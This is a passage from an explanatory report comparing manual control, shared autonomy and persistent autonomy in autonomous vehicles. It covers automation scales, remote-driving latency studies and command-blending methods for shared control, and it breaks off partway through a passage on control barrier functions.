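# Manual control, shared autonomy and persistent autonomy in autonomous vehicles

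## What are the three modes, and how do they differ?

An autonomous vehicle can carry out at least part of its task without a person steering it. Examples include driverless taxis, underwater survey craft, crewless ships, drones and planetary rovers, which differ widely in how much work they leave to people. Three modes of operation cover most of the range. In manual control, the operator (the person responsible for directing or supervising the vehicle, on board or at a distance) decides each movement, even if the machine keeps the vehicle stable. In shared autonomy, the machine performs part of the task and an engaged operator performs, directs or supervises the rest. In persistent autonomy, the vehicle pursues goals for long periods in a changing environment and recovers from its own failures without human help.

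Persistent autonomy looks like the hardest of the three modes to build and to assure, since no one is standing by to correct the vehicle's mistakes. Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Testing whether persistent autonomy is the hardest requires careful definitions, because writers have used both "persistent autonomy" and "shared autonomy" in more than one sense.

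### The control loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes a robot as working in a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot collects raw data from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors, and combines them over time into an estimate of where it is and what surrounds it. It then selects a behaviour that serves its goal and turns it into a path and motor commands. Its movement changes what the sensors pick up next, so the robot can correct itself when the new readings differ from what its plan predicted.

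To compare the three modes it helps to separate out two jobs that this account folds into the feedback. That gives five steps:

- Sense: gather data about the surroundings and the vehicle.
- Decide: choose what to do next.
- Act: carry it out with motors, rudders, brakes or a gripper.
- Monitor: check that the action had its intended effect and that the vehicle still works.
- Recover: when something has gone wrong, get back to the task by another attempt, another route or a new plan.

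The fallback is the person or system that must bring the vehicle to safety when normal operation fails. Unlike recovery, which lets the vehicle continue its job, a fallback may end the job by putting the vehicle in a minimal-risk condition, the safest stable state it can reach when it cannot continue. For example, a car might stop at the roadside, and an underwater vehicle might surface.

A real machine runs many loops at different speeds. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a four-rotor drone looks for objects in its camera images about 30 times a second and updates its map of the surroundings about twice a second. A planner revises the path roughly 10 times a second, while a flight controller adjusts the motors some 200 times a second to hold that path. A person can therefore replace one layer and leave the others running. Someone who flies the drone with a joystick replaces the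 planner, but the flight controller still balances the drone, far faster than a person could by hand.

Manual control can therefore involve a good deal of machinery, as long as a person decides, monitors, recovers and serves as the fallback. When the person does this from a distance over a communication link, engineers call it teleoperation, or remote driving on roads. In shared autonomy, the person and the machine divide the steps. The machine may do most of the sensing and acting and some of the deciding, while the operator picks among options, approves actions or watches for errors, and remains the fallback for at least some failures. In persistent autonomy, the machine does all five steps and is its own fallback, while the operator sets goals and reads results.

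### One valve, three ways

Suppose an oil company wants to close a valve on a seabed panel. A vehicle has to travel to the site, find the panel, identify the right valve, hold still in the current, grip the handle, turn it and confirm that it has moved.

Under manual control, a pilot on a ship operates an underwater vehicle through an umbilical cable, which carries video up and commands down. To turn a handle on a panel, the pilot finds the panel in the camera image, steers towards it, brings the gripper to the handle and judges how far to turn. If the handle slips, the pilot sees this and tries again. The vehicle makes small local decisions, such as those that keep it hovering in place. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) contrasts this with a crane, whose operator controls each axis of motion. In the 1970s, divers who lived under pressure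 for long periods maintained the North Sea platforms, but by the 1990s pilots with remotely operated vehicles had largely replaced them, according to the review.

Under shared autonomy, the pilot decides what the vehicle should do and the vehicle works out how to do it. One instruction, "go to the panel", replaces several minutes of steering. The vehicle navigates there, highlights on the screen the valve that matches its drawings, and waits for the pilot to confirm the choice. It then lines itself up, grips the valve and turns it. Meanwhile, the pilot watches, ready to stop the arm, and plans what to do if the valve sticks. In shared control, which is one form of shared autonomy, the pilot and the computer act at the same time. For example, the pilot pushes the arm forward with a joystick while the computer keeps the gripper square to the handle.

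Under persistent autonomy, the operator sets a goal, such as having this valve and thirty others in given positions by the end of the month, and leaves. The vehicle has to find the panel even if marine growth hides the markings or the map is a few metres out. If the handle does not turn, the vehicle has to detect this and decide whether to approach from the other side, clean the handle, postpone this valve and do the next one, or go back to a dock and recharge. If none of that works, it must move somewhere safe. The European research project PANDORA worked on a version of this task. When the Foundation published its review, the first commercial autonomous underwater vehicles were already inspecting equipment, but turning valves without a pilot was still a research aim.

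With the same valve and the same water, the three modes differ in who has to deal with an error. If the grip slips, a pilot can correct it with a few seconds of attention. Without a pilot, the designers must have either foreseen the slip or given the vehicle a general way of dealing with slips they did not foresee.

### Where the distinction comes from, and where it blurs

The vocabulary comes from the same review, which Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering research, published in October 2016. David Lane, a professor of autonomous systems engineering at Heriot-Watt University, led its five principal authors. They drew on a workshop of invited experts in London and an online consultation. The review covers all kinds of robots, from surgical tools to mining trucks.

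Lane and his co-authors describe a range of ways to divide decisions between a person and a machine. In advanced tele-operation, at one end of the range, the operator directs the machine from moment to moment while the machine maintains "stability and perhaps safety". In persistent autonomy, at the other end, the user decides on an overall goal and then largely leaves the machine alone. In shared autonomy, which lies between them, the machine offers courses of action or the user directs the flow of high-level tasks. Lane and his co-authors add that when skill shifts from the person to the machine, responsibility for safe operation shifts too.

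These are working definitions from a panel of experts, not based on an experiment, so the test is whether they sort real vehicles cleanly. The definition of shared autonomy does not quite do this. In the review's introduction, the operator in shared autonomy works closely with the machine and stays "fully engaged and situated with events". The review later applies the same term to mining, where a person operates a scoop to collect material and then hands control to an automated system, which drives the load through the tunnels to the delivery point. During the drive the operator is "simply an observer", so one person can oversee several vehicles at once. The authors expect more mining to work this way.

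Someone who watches six trucks is not fully engaged with any one of them. The term "shared autonomy" may be meant to describe the whole work cycle, in which the person loads and the machine hauls. But for safety, what matters is what happens when a truck goes wrong during the haul. If the design relies on the observer to notice and step in, then the observer is the fallback and needs to be engaged, however many trucks there are. If the truck stops itself and waits, and the mine keeps people out of the tunnel (as the mines in the review do), then the haul is closer to unattended operation, whatever the operator's job title. This report uses "shared autonomy" in the stricter sense, which requires an engaged operator.

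### The two ingredients of persistence

The review also contains two different accounts of persistent autonomy. In the introduction, persistently autonomous machines operate for extended periods in environments they know little or nothing about, adapt their purpose to unexpected events, and recover from errors in carrying out the task. The later passage on the range of interaction is about the absence of an attentive operator rather than endurance and self-recovery. There, the machine has a goal and people leave it alone.

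A vehicle can have the second property and lack the first. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) give a clear example, a scenario they presented to regulators and engineers at a workshop in Manchester. Two underwater robots inspect the poles that hold up a pier. People release them at a chosen spot, and the robots then find their own way to every pole, map it, examine it with stereo cameras and squeeze it at several heights with a two-finger gripper to test its soundness. Nobody steers them or approves their actions. But each robot's battery lasts four hours at most, and if it runs low or a fault occurs, the robot returns to the surface, where people retrieve it.

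Surfacing is a good minimal-risk condition for a small robot beside a pier. The robot only needs to recognise that something is wrong and float up, which spares its designers most of the work that persistence would require, such as enabling it to diagnose the fault or carry on with a broken sensor. A vehicle with a month of work ahead of it, far from any boat, cannot respond to every fault by surfacing, and under ice it could not surface at all.

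A vehicle can also operate for a long time under manual control. A remotely operated vehicle powered through its umbilical can work for as long as the ship has pilots to take the next shift, but a person is at the controls throughout, so this is not persistent autonomy.

The word "autonomous" can apply to more than one of the three modes. Abeywickrama and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that makes and executes a decision towards a goal without full, direct human control. The pier robots easily meet this definition, and a piloted vehicle that keeps itself hovering arguably does too. Evidence that an "autonomous" vehicle is safe or reliable may therefore come from a vehicle with a person closely involved in operating it, one that runs alone for an afternoon, or one that must operate and maintain itself for months. Only evidence from the last kind applies fully to persistent autonomy.

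### How the modes fit two older scales

Two numbered scales of automation are widely used, and neither includes duration. The older comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles. The scale's ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. At level 1, the person makes every decision. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists options, recommends one or selects one, and the person may decline. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ in how much it reports back. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job.

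The other scale applies only to road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, quotes SAE's definition of that task as the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of driving in traffic, and notes that it excludes strategic effort. The task includes steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing the destination.

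The upper levels also depend on fallback, described above, and on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A domain might be a mapped city district in dry weather or, for the valve robot, a known oil field with currents below a certain strength.

| Mode | Sheridan and Verplank | SAE International | Where the fit is poor |
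|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Level 1 | Level 0 | Neither scale grades the delay or the narrow view that come with teleoperation |
| Shared autonomy | Levels 2 to 6 | Levels 1 and 2 | An observer of several vehicles may have a veto without the attention to use it |
| No clean match | Levels 7 to 9 | Level 3 | At SAE Level 3 the machine does all the driving, but a person must still respond when it asks |
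| Persistent autonomy | Level 10 is nearest | Levels 4 and 5 are nearest | Neither scale requires long duration or self-recovery |

The match is fairly good at the lower end. SAE International leaves electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking out of its levels because they intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. This is consistent with a definition of manual control that allows the machine to keep the vehicle stable. The 1978 scale suits such devices less well because it grades decisions one at a time. Anti-lock brakes act without anyone's approval, which would put them near the top of the ten levels, yet a car that has them is still under manual control.

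Level 3 is hard to classify. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature that drives at low speed in dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins, the feature alerts the driver to resume driving. Until then the person has no driving to do, so this is not shared autonomy in the strict sense, but they must still be ready to take over. In an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016) explained that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that a system that can do all the driving within its domain may be unable to handle every failure. A Level 3 system therefore issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds.

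Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide to the SAE roles, lists the duties of the "fallback-ready user" who receives that request. The user must be receptive to requests and to vehicle failures that affect driving, take over in good time, and determine whether and how to reach a minimal-risk condition. These duties assume that someone who was not driving can take over within seconds and drive well, but research on takeovers gives reasons to doubt that.

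At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback and reach the minimal-risk condition without a person, but only within its operational design domain. A Level 4 taxi needs no driver in its mapped district, but its Level 4 classification does not cover an unmapped mountain road, where the system should not be operating. A Level 5 system is not restricted to a particular operational design domain.

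The line between Levels 3 and 4 has also become less sharp. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the 2021 edition allows some automated fallback at Level 3, so a Level 3 car may be able to stop itself in certain situations. The remaining difference is that a Level 4 system must always manage without the person, while the designers of a Level 3 system may still rely on one. The boundary could move again, since the joint international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

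Even Level 5 falls short of persistent autonomy. A Level 4 or Level 5 car that detects a fault, pulls over and waits for a technician meets the requirements of its level. Like the pier robot that floats to the surface, it has reached safety but stopped without finishing its job. The range of conditions a vehicle can handle is separate from how long it can operate without human help. A survey vehicle that spends months in one quiet stretch of ocean has a narrow domain but great endurance, while a Level 5 car that returns to a staffed depot every night would have a wide domain but little endurance.

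### A mode belongs to a function at a given time

SAE International ties the level of automation to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 0 in a side street and at Level 2 on the motorway ten minutes later. Common phrases like "a Level 2 car" or "an autonomous ship" wrongly suggest that the mode is a fixed property of the vehicle. Different functions can also be in different modes at once, as when an underwater vehicle holds its own depth while a pilot controls its arm.

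The mode depends on the role that the designers expect a person to play, whether or not the person plays it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person is still the driver and is neglecting the role. Similarly, a driver who is asleep while using a Level 2 system is still in shared autonomy but isn't doing their part, which is much more dangerous than riding in a vehicle designed to operate with nobody watching. These roles also carry legal duties.

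*StreetDrone completes first trial of transfer between three vehicle control modes* (Butcher, 2022) describes a trial on public roads in Oxford and London. The British company StreetDrone switched one vehicle between three states, which it called manual, autonomous and teleoperated. A safety driver on board first armed the vehicle with a key. A remote driver then had seven seconds to request control. If the remote driver did so, the vehicle entered teleoperation. Otherwise, it began to drive itself. The system cancelled teleoperation whenever network delay exceeded 200 milliseconds.

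The three states in StreetDrone's trial covered manual control and shared autonomy, but not persistent autonomy. Driving from the seat and driving remotely were both manual control, because a person decided every movement. The state the company called autonomous had a safety driver in the vehicle, which made it shared autonomy as long as that driver's job was to watch and step in.

The company's project manager suggested that a remote driver could help at complex junctions that the automated system cannot handle. But the trial allowed no direct change from autonomous driving to teleoperation. The safety driver had to turn the arming key for every change into a non-manual state, so a vehicle with nobody on board could not have passed control to a remote driver at such a junction.

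## What does manual control require of the operator?

Under manual control, the operator must perceive the surroundings, predict what will happen next, give commands, and correct them when the vehicle does not respond as expected, all while the vehicle is moving. A driver approaching a red light sees the light and the stop line, judges how much road is left, and presses the brake. If the car slows too little, the driver feels this almost at once and presses harder.

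Perceiving and predicting together give the operator situation awareness, an understanding of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. A driver in the vehicle gets much of this without effort, but a remote driver has to build it from the information the vehicle sends, which is always slightly out of date.

### What a remote driver loses

A driver in the vehicle sees the road in depth, notices movement at the edge of vision, hears a siren before the ambulance appears, and feels braking and cornering. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) describes how remote driving weakens all of these. The cameras cover a limited field of view, the flat picture makes distances hard to judge, and the operator neither feels the forces on the vehicle nor hears its surroundings. Darkness and glare degrade the picture further.

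Designers can restore some of the sensory information that remote drivers lack. Vay runs a commercial car-sharing service with remotely driven cars, and its control station in Las Vegas has three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Microphones on the outside of the car send traffic noise to the driver's headphones. Lines on the screen show the car's predicted path, with a one-metre margin on each side for things like opening car doors. Another display shows the forces of braking and acceleration, since the driver cannot feel them.

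Reading a force from a display is harder than feeling it. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) surveyed 19 of Vay's remote drivers, and 11 found braking a challenge, more than for any other task. One driver had trouble judging how much pressure to use when stopping. With practice, the drivers developed habits to compensate, such as releasing the accelerator a few metres before they thought they needed to brake.

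A better picture might also help. Kuczma and colleagues tested this with a real, car-sized vehicle on a 40-metre course in a car park. Eighteen people, mostly students with little experience of teleoperation, each drove three laps from a nearby control station. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, steer through a chicane and stop at a line. They drove one lap with ordinary camera video, one with a view from above built from laser scanner (LiDAR) measurements, and one with front video and the laser view together. After each lap they rated how usable the display was and how hard they had worked.

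| Average per lap | Cameras | Laser scanner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload (out of 100, lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time (seconds) | 149 | 168 | 144 |
| Distance from the stop line (cm) | 45 | 28 | 27 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The drivers clearly preferred the combined view, but workload and lap time differed statistically significantly only between the combined view and the laser view alone. Collisions did not differ significantly between displays, and drivers averaged the fewest with plain cameras. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", but their collision counts do not support this.

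The video link in this experiment added no more than 25 milliseconds, although the team did not measure the total delay. The drivers still hit more than one obstacle per lap on average, which suggests that the lack of depth and feel makes remote driving harder even over a fast link. The drivers' inexperience may also have contributed. Nobody drove the course from the driver's seat for comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

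### The teleoperation loop

Every command from a remote driver depends on a chain of equipment. Each link adds delay, and several also lose information.

1. **Camera.** The camera records separate frames. At 15 frames a second, the rate in the car-park experiment, an event can wait up to 67 milliseconds for the next frame. Anything outside the frame is lost.
2. **Encoding.** A computer in the vehicle compresses the video to fit the link, which takes time and removes fine detail.
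3. **Network.** The video crosses a mobile network, where delay varies from moment to moment and some data may never arrive.
4. **Display.** The control station holds the incoming data briefly to smooth out irregular arrivals, then decodes it and draws the picture.
5. **Human reaction.** The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves the wheel or a pedal.
6. **Command.** The station turns that movement into data and sends it back over the network.
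7. **Actuator.** The vehicle's computer converts the data into control signals, and motors turn the wheels or apply the brakes.

The operator sees the result only after it has passed through the first four steps again.

Engineers usually measure only the delay from camera to screen. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) also measured the delay from the operator's steering wheel to the car's. They timed the steering with motion sensors on both wheels, and the video with a small light in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the operator's screen. Over commercial 4G and 5G networks in Luxembourg, the two delays together averaged about 500 milliseconds, excluding the operator's reaction time. Steering accounted for up to 60% of the total.

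The car stood still during these tests because the sensors' cables restricted its movement. A moving car may have a less steady connection. StreetDrone's cut-off of 200 milliseconds applied to network delay, so the total delay, including the camera, screen and motors, could have been considerably longer.

When the operator's video is delayed, the car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay before the operator sees the scene. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds means it has travelled 4.2 metres, about its own length.

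Suppose a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead of this car. The driver takes one second to react, and hard braking on a dry road then takes about 12 metres. With a driver on board, the car travels 13.9 metres before braking, which leaves 16.1 metres, enough to stop. With a remote driver who reacts just as fast, the car travels a further 4.2 metres because the picture arrives late and, if the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the brakes, another 2.8 metres. That leaves 9.2 metres, so the car hits the child at about 24 km/h.

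Provost and colleagues cite two earlier studies on acceptable delay. One found that performance began to suffer at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable beyond 500, and the other recommended a maximum of 170. The delay in Provost and colleagues' own system was well above the recommended maximum. Any single limit is only a rough guide, because in half a second a vehicle travels 6.9 metres at 50 km/h but only 1.4 metres at 10 km/h.

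### How delay upsets steering

Delay causes late braking and also interferes with the operator's steering corrections. Suppose the car drifts left and the operator steers right. The picture does not yet show the car responding, so the operator steers further right. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the car has turned too far, and the operator has to steer back to the left. These swings can grow until the car leaves its lane.

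Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, used a driving simulator to study how delay affects remote driving. They modelled the video delay and the command delay separately, so each command was based on an old image and took effect only after a further delay. A computer program steered from the delayed video at a target speed of 30 km/h, on routes with straights, right-angle turns and long curves. They tested six combinations of delay, with 30 runs each.

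The program completed every route with a video delay of 150 milliseconds, but fewer than half at 225 milliseconds, because the swings became too large for it to control. The distance the car travels in the extra 75 milliseconds, only about 60 centimetres, does not alone explain the failures. Adding a delay to the commands made the program fail sooner.

These figures are not limits for human drivers, because the program kept the same steering settings throughout. A person might learn to steer more gently, but would also add reaction time that the program did not have. The sudden drop still matters for testing, because a remote-driving system that works well at one delay may fail at a slightly longer one. Engineers therefore need to test it at longer delays than they expect.

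Khalil and Kwon also kept each delay constant, but delays on real networks vary. According to earlier research cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), remote driving works better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. This is probably because a driver can get used to braking four metres early only if that distance stays the same.

One remedy is a predictive display, which shows the operator an estimate of where the vehicle and the moving objects around it are now. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes several such designs. A prediction can compensate for steady motion, but not for a child who steps out after the camera has captured the latest image. It also doesn't help if the connection fails altogether, so even a vehicle under manual control needs some way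 of reaching a safe stop by itself.

### Remote driving in city traffic

Vay's records from Las Vegas are valuable because simulators and car parks leave out most of what makes driving difficult. The records concern remote driving rather than remote assistance. In remote assistance, the vehicle controls its own motion and a distant person only supplies information. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) take this distinction from the SAE standard in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*.

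Hans and Adamy analysed 14,292 km driven by 25 trainee remote drivers between August 2023 and December 2024. A safety driver sat in the car and could override the trainee with the pedals or steering wheel. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about once every 78 km. Common mistakes included braking late for signs and reacting too late to other road users.

Most of these mistakes were not close to causing a crash. In 104 cases, the car had forced or would have forced other road users to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or the trainee had committed a minor offence such as missing a stop sign. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car. The trainees also improved quickly, with interventions falling sharply over the first 400 km of experience and then levelling off.

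The trainees drove in favourable conditions, only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, and on streets with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less. The count leaves out technical failures and other people's mistakes, so the safety drivers may have stepped in more than 183 times. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department. The study also has no comparison group of new drivers in ordinary cars on the same streets. It gives good evidence that people get better at remote driving, but because of these limits it cannot show whether a trained remote driver is as safe as a driver in the seat.

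### Direct and safeguarded teleoperation

In direct teleoperation, described so far, the vehicle does whatever the operator commands. In safeguarded teleoperation, the vehicle checks each command against its own sensors and blocks any that would be dangerous. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, gives collision avoidance and stability as typical reasons for blocking a command. If the operator drives towards a ditch, the vehicle stops before the edge, but it does not try to work out where the operator wanted to go or look for another way round.

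Safeguarded teleoperation still counts as manual control because the machine can stop a movement but cannot choose a new one. The operator has to watch, plan and steer, and find another route when the machine blocks a movement.

The terminology varies, however. Majstorović and colleagues use "shared control" for any system that overrides a remote driver's commands to prevent a crash. Some of the systems they describe not only block commands but also calculate their own steering to get past an obstacle. Those systems belong to shared autonomy, because part of the movement comes from the machine.

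In remote driving, a safeguard runs on the vehicle, so it can react without waiting for the network, even to an obstacle that has not yet appeared on the operator's screen. But its reliability depends on the vehicle's sensors and software. Feng and colleagues note that systems that judge terrain by its shape may mistake a bush for a solid obstacle and stop the robot from taking a path the operator knows is passable. Some designs let the operator override the safeguard, but this removes the protection when the operator is wrong.

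### The costs and benefits of constant attention

Manual control needs roughly one operator for every moving vehicle. Vay's trainees spent about 648 hours covering 14,292 km, an average of 22 km per hour of remote driver time, and each car also carried a safety driver. Outside training, Vay also runs cars with nobody inside. A remote driver can park one of these and move on to the next, so Vay can have more cars than remote drivers, but it still needs one driver for each car being driven remotely at any given time.

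The work is also tiring. One of Vay's most experienced drivers, with more than 3,000 km of remote driving, said that the job always demands high concentration. Hans and Adamy also cite earlier research finding that remote driving makes people more prone to motion sickness. Little of this evidence concerns fatigue directly. Laps of two or three minutes are too short to show how well someone drives at the end of a shift, and the Las Vegas study did not break down mistakes by time on duty.

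Manual control works well for remotely operated underwater vehicles despite these demands. The vehicle has an umbilical cable, so it does not depend on a mobile network. It also moves slowly and can usually hover while the pilot decides what to do. A car in traffic has neither advantage. However, the cable ties the vehicle to a crewed ship, which adds to the expense.

According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation review, the switch from North Sea divers to these vehicles reduced deaths and injuries. The review gives no figures and describes the change as part of a wider improvement in the industry's safety culture, so it is uncertain how much of the reduction came from the vehicles. The main benefit probably came from moving people out of the water, since a pilot on a ship does not face the dangers of living and working under pressure. Remote driving on city streets offers less of this protection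 because pedestrians and other drivers are still on the road.

The benefit of these demands is that the operator is already paying attention when something goes wrong. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation review, experts judged that someone who directs a machine from moment to moment is better able to notice and correct unsafe operation, and that this may be the main reason to keep a person in the loop. The operator knows what the vehicle was doing a second ago and what the last command was, so does not have to work out the situation from scratch. This advantage has limits, since the trainees in Las Vegas were driving the whole time and someone in the car still had to correct them 183 times.

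## How does shared autonomy divide the work between person and machine?

Shared autonomy hands some of the remote driver's demanding work to the machine and leaves the rest to an engaged operator. Designers have found four main ways to divide it:

- Command blending: a computer combines the person's command and the machine's command into one. The operator gives continuous input, as in manual control.
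- Haptic shared control: the person and a motor push on the same steering wheel or stick, so each acts against or with the other. This also needs continuous input.
- Trajectory guidance: the person draws a path, or picks one from a list, and the vehicle follows it. The operator makes occasional choices.
- Traded control: the person and the machine take turns, and whoever has the turn drives alone. The operator alternates between driving and supervising.

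Blending and haptic control are both forms of shared control.

### Blending two commands

The usual way to blend is to take a weighted average:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u_human is the person's command, such as a steering angle, u_machine is the command the machine would give by itself, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If the person steers 4 degrees right, the machine would steer 10 degrees right and a is 0.5, the wheels turn 7 degrees right. The person has full control when a is 1, and the machine does when a is 0. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) therefore treats traded control as a special case of blending, in which a switches between 0 and 1.

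*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes a shared-control procedure for a robot that carries a person or follows a person's commands. The computer records the operator's input and the robot's position, uses an ordinary path planner to compute its own command, sets how much weight each command gets, and adds the two together. Builders of powered wheelchairs have used this method widely.

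To produce a helpful command, the machine needs to know where the person wants to go. Some systems ask. Others work it out from the person's movements, which engineers call intent inference. One common approach keeps a list of possible goals and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(commands | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a pilot is steering an underwater vehicle towards a panel with two valves, and the machine first gives each valve a 50% chance of being the target. The pilot pushes the stick left. If pilots heading for the left valve push left 80% of the time, and pilots heading for the right valve do so 20% of the time, the chance that the pilot wants the left valve rises to 80%. A second push left raises it to 94%. The machine can now start steering towards that valve.

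This calculation treats each push as independent evidence. If the pilot wants the right valve but is going around a pipe, the pipe is the reason for both pushes, and the machine assigns a high probability to the wrong valve.

### Setting the weight

According to Trautman, much of the research on shared control consists of inventing rules for how much weight to give the machine. A designer might give it more weight when its estimate of the person's goal has high confidence, when the person has been unreliable, or when the person's command looks dangerous.

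Another option is to give the machine more weight as the vehicle strays from its intended path. *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy* (Provan and Sohége, 2018) tested this in a simulation of a car changing lanes twice, with a computer program as the driver. With the program's command set to zero to represent a sleeping driver, the car strayed a long way before the machine had enough weight to pull it back. The car avoided a crash either way, but it did much better when the machine had most of the weight from the start.

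The formula causes part of the trouble by treating no input as a command to go straight. If a is 0.5, the machine commands 10 degrees of steering and the person does nothing, the wheels turn only 5 degrees. A blending system therefore needs a way to distinguish a command to go straight from a lack of input.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, dealt with this by giving the machine full control whenever the person's input was close to zero. They worked with a robot arm rather than a vehicle. An AI model turned camera images and a written instruction into movements, and a person could correct it with a gamepad. They compared three rules for the weight while the person was giving input:

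- Takeover: the person gets full control.
- Equal blending: each side gets half.
- Agreement: the machine's weight depends on the angle θ between the two commands, as 1/(1 + e^(−6·cos θ)).

The agreement rule gives the person more control as their command diverges from the machine's. The machine gets 99.8% of the weight when both commands point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles and 0.2% when they are opposite.

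Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, and thirteen of them did two more with a real arm, such as stacking cups.

| | Machine alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success with the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |

With the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the person alone, even though people gave input less than half the time. In simulation, equal blending gave no improvement, and people reported a higher workload with it. Zhou and colleagues suggest the workload was higher because one task required a long movement directly against the machine's, and with equal weights the two commands largely cancelled out.

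The machine performed very poorly at these tasks alone, so the results apply best to a capable person working with a weak machine. Assistance may add less when the person is already skilled. In a user study of *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a shared-control system for robot navigation, some experts who could drive smoothly without help noticed little difference when they used the system.

### When two safe commands make a dangerous one

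Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a rock. The person steers 10 degrees left to pass it on one side, and the machine steers 10 degrees right to pass it on the other. Either command would avoid the rock. Counting right as positive, equal weights give:

u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (+10) = 0

The vehicle drives straight into the rock.

Small changes to the weight do not help. In this example the formula reduces to u = 10 − 20a, so if the rock blocks every direction within 6 degrees of straight ahead, the vehicle hits it at any weight between 0.2 and 0.8. This happens because the safe directions lie in two separate groups, and an average of one from each can fall in the gap between them. A set with this property is called non-convex.

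Researchers have also produced this failure in tests. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a computer search for situations in which a robot and a simulated person fail together. The search found collisions even when the person acted almost perfectly, because the robot and the person sometimes aimed for opposite sides of an obstacle.

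Zhou and colleagues' agreement rule would avoid the rock in this example. The commands are only 20 degrees apart, so the rule would count them as agreeing and give the machine 99.6% of the weight, and the vehicle would pass the rock on the right. But if the person steered 45 degrees left and the machine 45 degrees right, the commands would be at right angles, so the rule would weight them equally and the vehicle would go straight ahead.

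A simpler remedy is a collision guard, which blocks the person's dangerous commands, as in safeguarded teleoperation. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), Trautman gives an example of this method's drawback. A robot's operator hears that a lift is about to arrive for a waiting crowd and steers straight ahead, knowing that the crowd will soon clear. The guard detects people in the way and overrides the command, leaving the robot stuck at the edge of the moving crowd. The guard protects against a distracted operator's mistakes, but it also discards information that an attentive operator has and the machine lacks.

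Trautman's solution is for the machine to keep several possible paths and use the person's command to choose among them. In ordinary blending, the machine picks one path before taking the command into account. In Trautman's version, it scores each path by multiplying the path's quality by its agreement with the command. One measure of agreement is exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the difference between the path and the command, and γ sets how far the machine may depart from the command.

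For the rock, suppose the machine scores right at 0.55, left at 0.45 and straight ahead at 0, and γ is 200 when angles are in degrees. The person has steered 10 degrees left:

| Path | Machine's score | Agreement with person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees right | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 10 degrees left | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

The vehicle goes left because the person preferred that path, even though the machine rated it slightly worse. It does not take the path down the middle, no matter how close that path is to both commands.

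Trautman proves that this method is optimal by its own measure, which combines safety, efficiency and agreement. The proof depends on good predictions of the person, the robot and everything around them, which he acknowledges designers do not know in advance and have to approximate. His 2016 examples are thought experiments, so they show how blending can fail but not how often it does.

Some newer systems put a safety filter after the blend. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes this family of methods as its basis, and notes that linear blending remains one of the most widely used approaches despite its known failure. A control barrier function is a number h that is positive while the system is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a margin. The filter allows h to fall only at a limited rate:

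dh/dt ≥ −k·h

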